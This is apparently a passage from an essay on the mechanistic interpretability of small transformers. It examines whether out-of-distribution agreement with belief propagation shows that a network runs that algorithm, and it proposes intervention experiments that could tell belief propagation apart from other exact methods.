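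Early in training both parts grow, because both classify the easy pairs correctly. After that, training on disconnected graphs weakens the degree part, which predicts false connections in them, while training on connected pairs more than $3^L$ links apart strengthens it, because the path part can't reach that far. Which part dominates depends on the balance between these two effects.

This suggests removing the training graphs that are too large for the network. When Ye and colleagues restricted training to graphs within the network's limit, the path part made up nearly all of a one-layer simplified network's weights. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on graphs of diameter at most 9 solved the two-chain graphs and also did better on cliques.

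The training graphs can also be too easy. One-layer networks, which can reach distance 3, did best overall when the training graphs were limited to distance 3. With a limit of 2, they handled short chains but not longer ones, and with a limit of 4, they struggled on both. Including a small share of oversized graphs in training did not hurt performance.

The simplified network's weights are evidence of the algorithm it uses, but the main evidence for the ordinary transformer is that it gives correct answers on new graphs. A search that spreads outward from each node would also give correct answers, without computing any matrix powers.

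### From function to algorithm

The same gap exists between agreeing with BP and running it. The argument from shifted data has five steps:

1. On inputs that were rare or absent in training, the network's probabilities agree with those of BP run with the training parameters.
2. A network that had only memorised examples or learned shallow patterns would disagree with BP on many of these inputs.
3. The network has therefore probably learned the training model's conditional probabilities over a wide range of inputs.
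4. Every exact algorithm for that model gives the same conditional probabilities on every input the model allows.
5. The agreement is therefore no reason to prefer BP to another exact algorithm.

The network and the exact answer have to agree on whole distributions. Besides the entropy comparison, Agarwal and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018 between their HMM network and the exact answer at the training length. These figures can't both be right, because Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to 0.0074 for a divergence that small. Either figure would still indicate close agreement.

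The claim that exact algorithms agree follows from the definition of a conditional probability. If $e$ is the evidence and $h$ stands for the other hidden variables,

$$p(x_i\mid e)=\frac{\sum_h p(x_i,h,e)}{p(e)}.$$

This fixes the answer but not the order in which to add up the terms. BP, a brute-force sum and the one-step decoding shortcut all compute the same number. The consequence for testing is clearest in terms of odds:

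$$\frac{P(\text{BP}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{BP})}{P(\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{BP})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{rival})}.$$

If the rival algorithm is also exact, the last ratio is 1, so passing any number of these tests leaves the odds unchanged. Impossible inputs are an exception, because the answer is undefined when $p(e)=0$ and two exact algorithms may fail in different ways. Testing with such inputs would first require specifying what a network running BP does with a message made of zeros.

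Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing their result as "a statement about the input-output function the transformer computes". But they also take the results on longer sequences as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm, which is a claim about how the network computes that function.

A network may also use different methods on different inputs. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) shows that one small transformer can use two coexisting modes of inference to recognise tasks from training and adapt to new ones. An out-of-distribution test may therefore reveal a method that the network doesn't use on inputs like those in its training data.

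### Do limits on depth, memory and data settle it?

One could reply that a network's fixed number of layers, limited number of weights and finite training set restrict which algorithms it can use, and so may make BP's rivals implausible. This argument concerns the odds before the test, which are the first ratio on the right of the odds formula.

Limited memory is a good argument against the network using a lookup table, since the four-layer tree network has about 2.3 million weights and there are 17 billion possible inputs with one masked leaf. It doesn't rule out the exact alternatives to belief propagation, which fit easily into the trained network's 128-entry vectors.

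The networks' depth is evidence against BP in its usual form, because both the two passes through the tree and the step-by-step forward algorithm take more steps than the networks have layers. Rival algorithms that regroup the calculation fit within those layers more easily. But a layer may be able to do more than one step, so the number of layers doesn't rule out BP.

We learn more from an architecture's limits when we work out in detail what they allow. Piotrowski and colleagues did this and correctly predicted that a single attention head would fail on certain HMMs.

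BP and its exact rivals use the same production probabilities, so none of them needs more examples to estimate the model. But the amount of data may affect which one a network learns. Doshi and colleagues found signs of the shortcut in some networks and of two-pass BP in others, depending partly on the size of the training set, which could not have been predicted from parameter counts.

The reply is more useful as the basis for an experiment. For an alphabet of $q$ symbols and a tree with four levels, the hand-built recursion needs $q^2+2q+4$ entries, which is 124 for ten symbols and 147 for eleven. With eleven symbols, it no longer fits into 128-entry vectors. If four-layer networks got worse as the alphabet grew, and eight-layer networks of the same width did not, this would suggest that the deeper networks had room for a second pass. The threshold probably wouldn't be sharp, because networks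 can store more quantities in a vector than it has entries.

### The right reference for a shifted test

It is tempting to compare a network with the best achievable score on the test data. But a network can't know that the distribution has changed unless the input shows it. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training leads to

$$q(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p_{\text{train}}(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta,$$

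where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the data model and $p_{\text{train}}$ for their distribution in training. This is the mismatched oracle. It may use whatever the input reveals about $\theta$, such as an HMM's tables in a header, and it relies on the training distribution for everything else.

If a network trained on full trees had reached the best score on filtered ones, it would therefore have failed the test for $\mathrm{BP}_0$, just as the rule that copies one leaf does in the two-leaf example.

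Comparing a network with the wrong reference method can also make it look worse than it is. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, accuracy falls from about 78% for offsets of the training size to about 64% for offsets three times as large. The correlation between the network's output and the true log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, falls from 0.86 to 0.57. The paper attributes this to heuristics that work only near the training distribution. Heuristics may be the cause, but an exact method that assumed offsets of the training size would also lose accuracy. Comparing the network with that method would show how much of the drop comes from the wrong assumption and how much from poor inference.

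The same question arises for the transformer that inferred links between binary variables. On unseen lattices, it tended to predict graphs with the link density of the training graphs. An exact Bayesian method with the training graphs as its prior would also favor that density, particularly where the observations are weak.

In the connectivity task, whether a path exists depends only on the graph, not on how common such graphs are. The correct answer is therefore the same under the training and test distributions, so the failure on chains and cliques can't be explained by the model giving answers that were correct for the training distribution.

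### How a correct algorithm can fail

A network may fail under distribution shift for reasons other than memorisation, such as too little depth. In the connectivity study, a two-layer network that follows paths correctly gets every pair right up to distance 9, then misses connections at distance 10. Someone who tested it only on long chains might conclude that it had memorised its training graphs. Plotting accuracy against distance would show a sharp drop at the distance the theory predicts. The degree shortcut, by contrast, fails even on cliques, where all connected nodes are direct neighbours.

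Untrained position vectors may have caused the HMM network's errors on long sequences. To check, researchers could place the 20-symbol training sequences at random starting points within a window of 50 positions. This would give every position vector some training without making any sequence longer. If the errors on 50-symbol sequences disappeared, untrained position vectors would have been the cause.

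Small numerical errors can also build up. Suppose a network collects evidence about a hidden cause that never changes, and each step adds 0.01 too much to the log-odds. A belief that should be 0.5 is then 0.55 after 20 steps and 0.62 after 50. This drift starts at the first step, whereas errors from untrained positions start only past the training length. It also requires a task in which old errors persist, and in the random five-state HMMs they fade.

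### Inferring an algorithm from behaviour

Some recent work tries to infer more from behaviour alone. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trains transformers to continue sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. It compares each network's predictions with those of four candidate predictors. Two rely on chains memorised from training, and two generalise to new chains. In each pair, one predictor uses single-symbol frequencies and the other uses pairs of symbols. The network's predictions almost always approximate one of the four, and which one depends on the number of training chains and the length of training.

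Comparing a network with several candidate algorithms is better than comparing it with a single oracle, because the candidates make different predictions. This method would not distinguish two exact algorithms, whose predictions are the same. The study calls the regions where one candidate fits "algorithmic phases", but each comparison identifies only the function the network computes, not the algorithm it uses.

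Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a trained network learns a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets. If what it had learned was organised around Newton's laws, it should have learned to predict the forces easily, but its predictions were poor, and equations fitted to them differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

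The task may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the trajectory contains little information about it. The comparison model that recovered the correct law received the masses directly.

The results on Othello don't have this problem, because the moves determine the board. Vafa and colleagues gave random labels to boards, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. The networks often grouped boards by their legal next moves, which is all their original task required.

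The method would suit the tree grammar, where researchers could attach random labels to the top symbols of four-leaf blocks, train the network on a few blocks, and test whether it gives the same label to other blocks with the same top symbol. This would show whether the network readily uses BP's upward summaries. But rival exact algorithms use these summaries too, so the result would not distinguish BP from them. Further training also changes the network, so the result would show what it can easily learn and give only indirect evidence of how it computed its earlier predictions.

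### A stronger test

A test that could favour BP over another exact method would have to examine what happens inside the network. Its predictions should be written down first, because BP has many versions and one could otherwise be chosen afterwards to fit the results. Doshi and colleagues, for instance, set the rate at which old messages fade to a value that fitted their transformers well. This is reasonable in exploratory work, but the choice should then be tested on a new set of networks.

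The two-level tree with two symbols shows what such a prediction might look like. The first leaf is masked and its sibling is 0. On its downward pass, BP combines the sibling with a belief $b$ that their parent is 0, which comes from the other half of the tree. The predicted probability that the masked leaf is 0 is

$$\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b+0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

In the original example, the belief $b$ is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.941. Changing the belief to 0.5 inside the network should change the prediction to 0.800, and changing it to 0.2 should give 0.500. The rival algorithms don't compute this belief.

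| Algorithm | Belief about the parent from the other half of the tree | Work with 8 of 16 leaves hidden, in the four-symbol tree |
|---|---|---|
| BP with two passes | Present, and controls the prediction as above | The same two passes |
| Hand-built recursion without a downward pass | Absent | The same four layers |
| Trying every way to fill the gaps | Absent | 65,536 combinations |

The last column describes a shift that should separate algorithms that agree in principle but differ under realistic limits. A small network can try all four symbols for one masked leaf but not all 65,536 combinations for eight. Researchers could train with up to four masked leaves and test with eight, which also forces the network to combine uncertain messages. Graphs with strong loops and HMMs with long uninformative stretches serve the same purpose for approximate methods, because BP, exact inference and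 short windows give different answers on them.

The interventions also need controls, because BP passing a causal test doesn't rule out other algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and finds that several algorithms can pass the same kind of causal test on one network. Researchers should therefore fit BP and each rival algorithm with the same method and the same flexibility, and compare how well they predict the effects of interventions.

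A negative result is just as hard to interpret, since the belief may be present in a form that the method can't find. Researchers could check for this with two reference networks, one trained to compute BP's messages step by step and the other trained on the steps of the recursion. If the method can't tell these two apart, it can't identify which computation an unknown network uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a related algorithm, which estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

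The whole procedure should be run on several networks trained from different random weights. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for small sets of directions in the activations that are necessary and sufficient for a task. In transformers trained on a Markov chain, these directions were almost perpendicular from one network to the next, but the dynamics recovered from them were the same. The place where a network stores a message therefore probably varies between training runs, but changing the message should have the same effect across networks.

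Finally, one experiment should combine the shift and the intervention. Researchers would locate the parent's belief using ordinary sequences, keep that location fixed, and then change the belief on sequences with eight hidden leaves. If the predictions still followed the formula for $b$, the network would be using a belief about a hidden symbol as BP does, on inputs not covered by its training or by the search for that belief.
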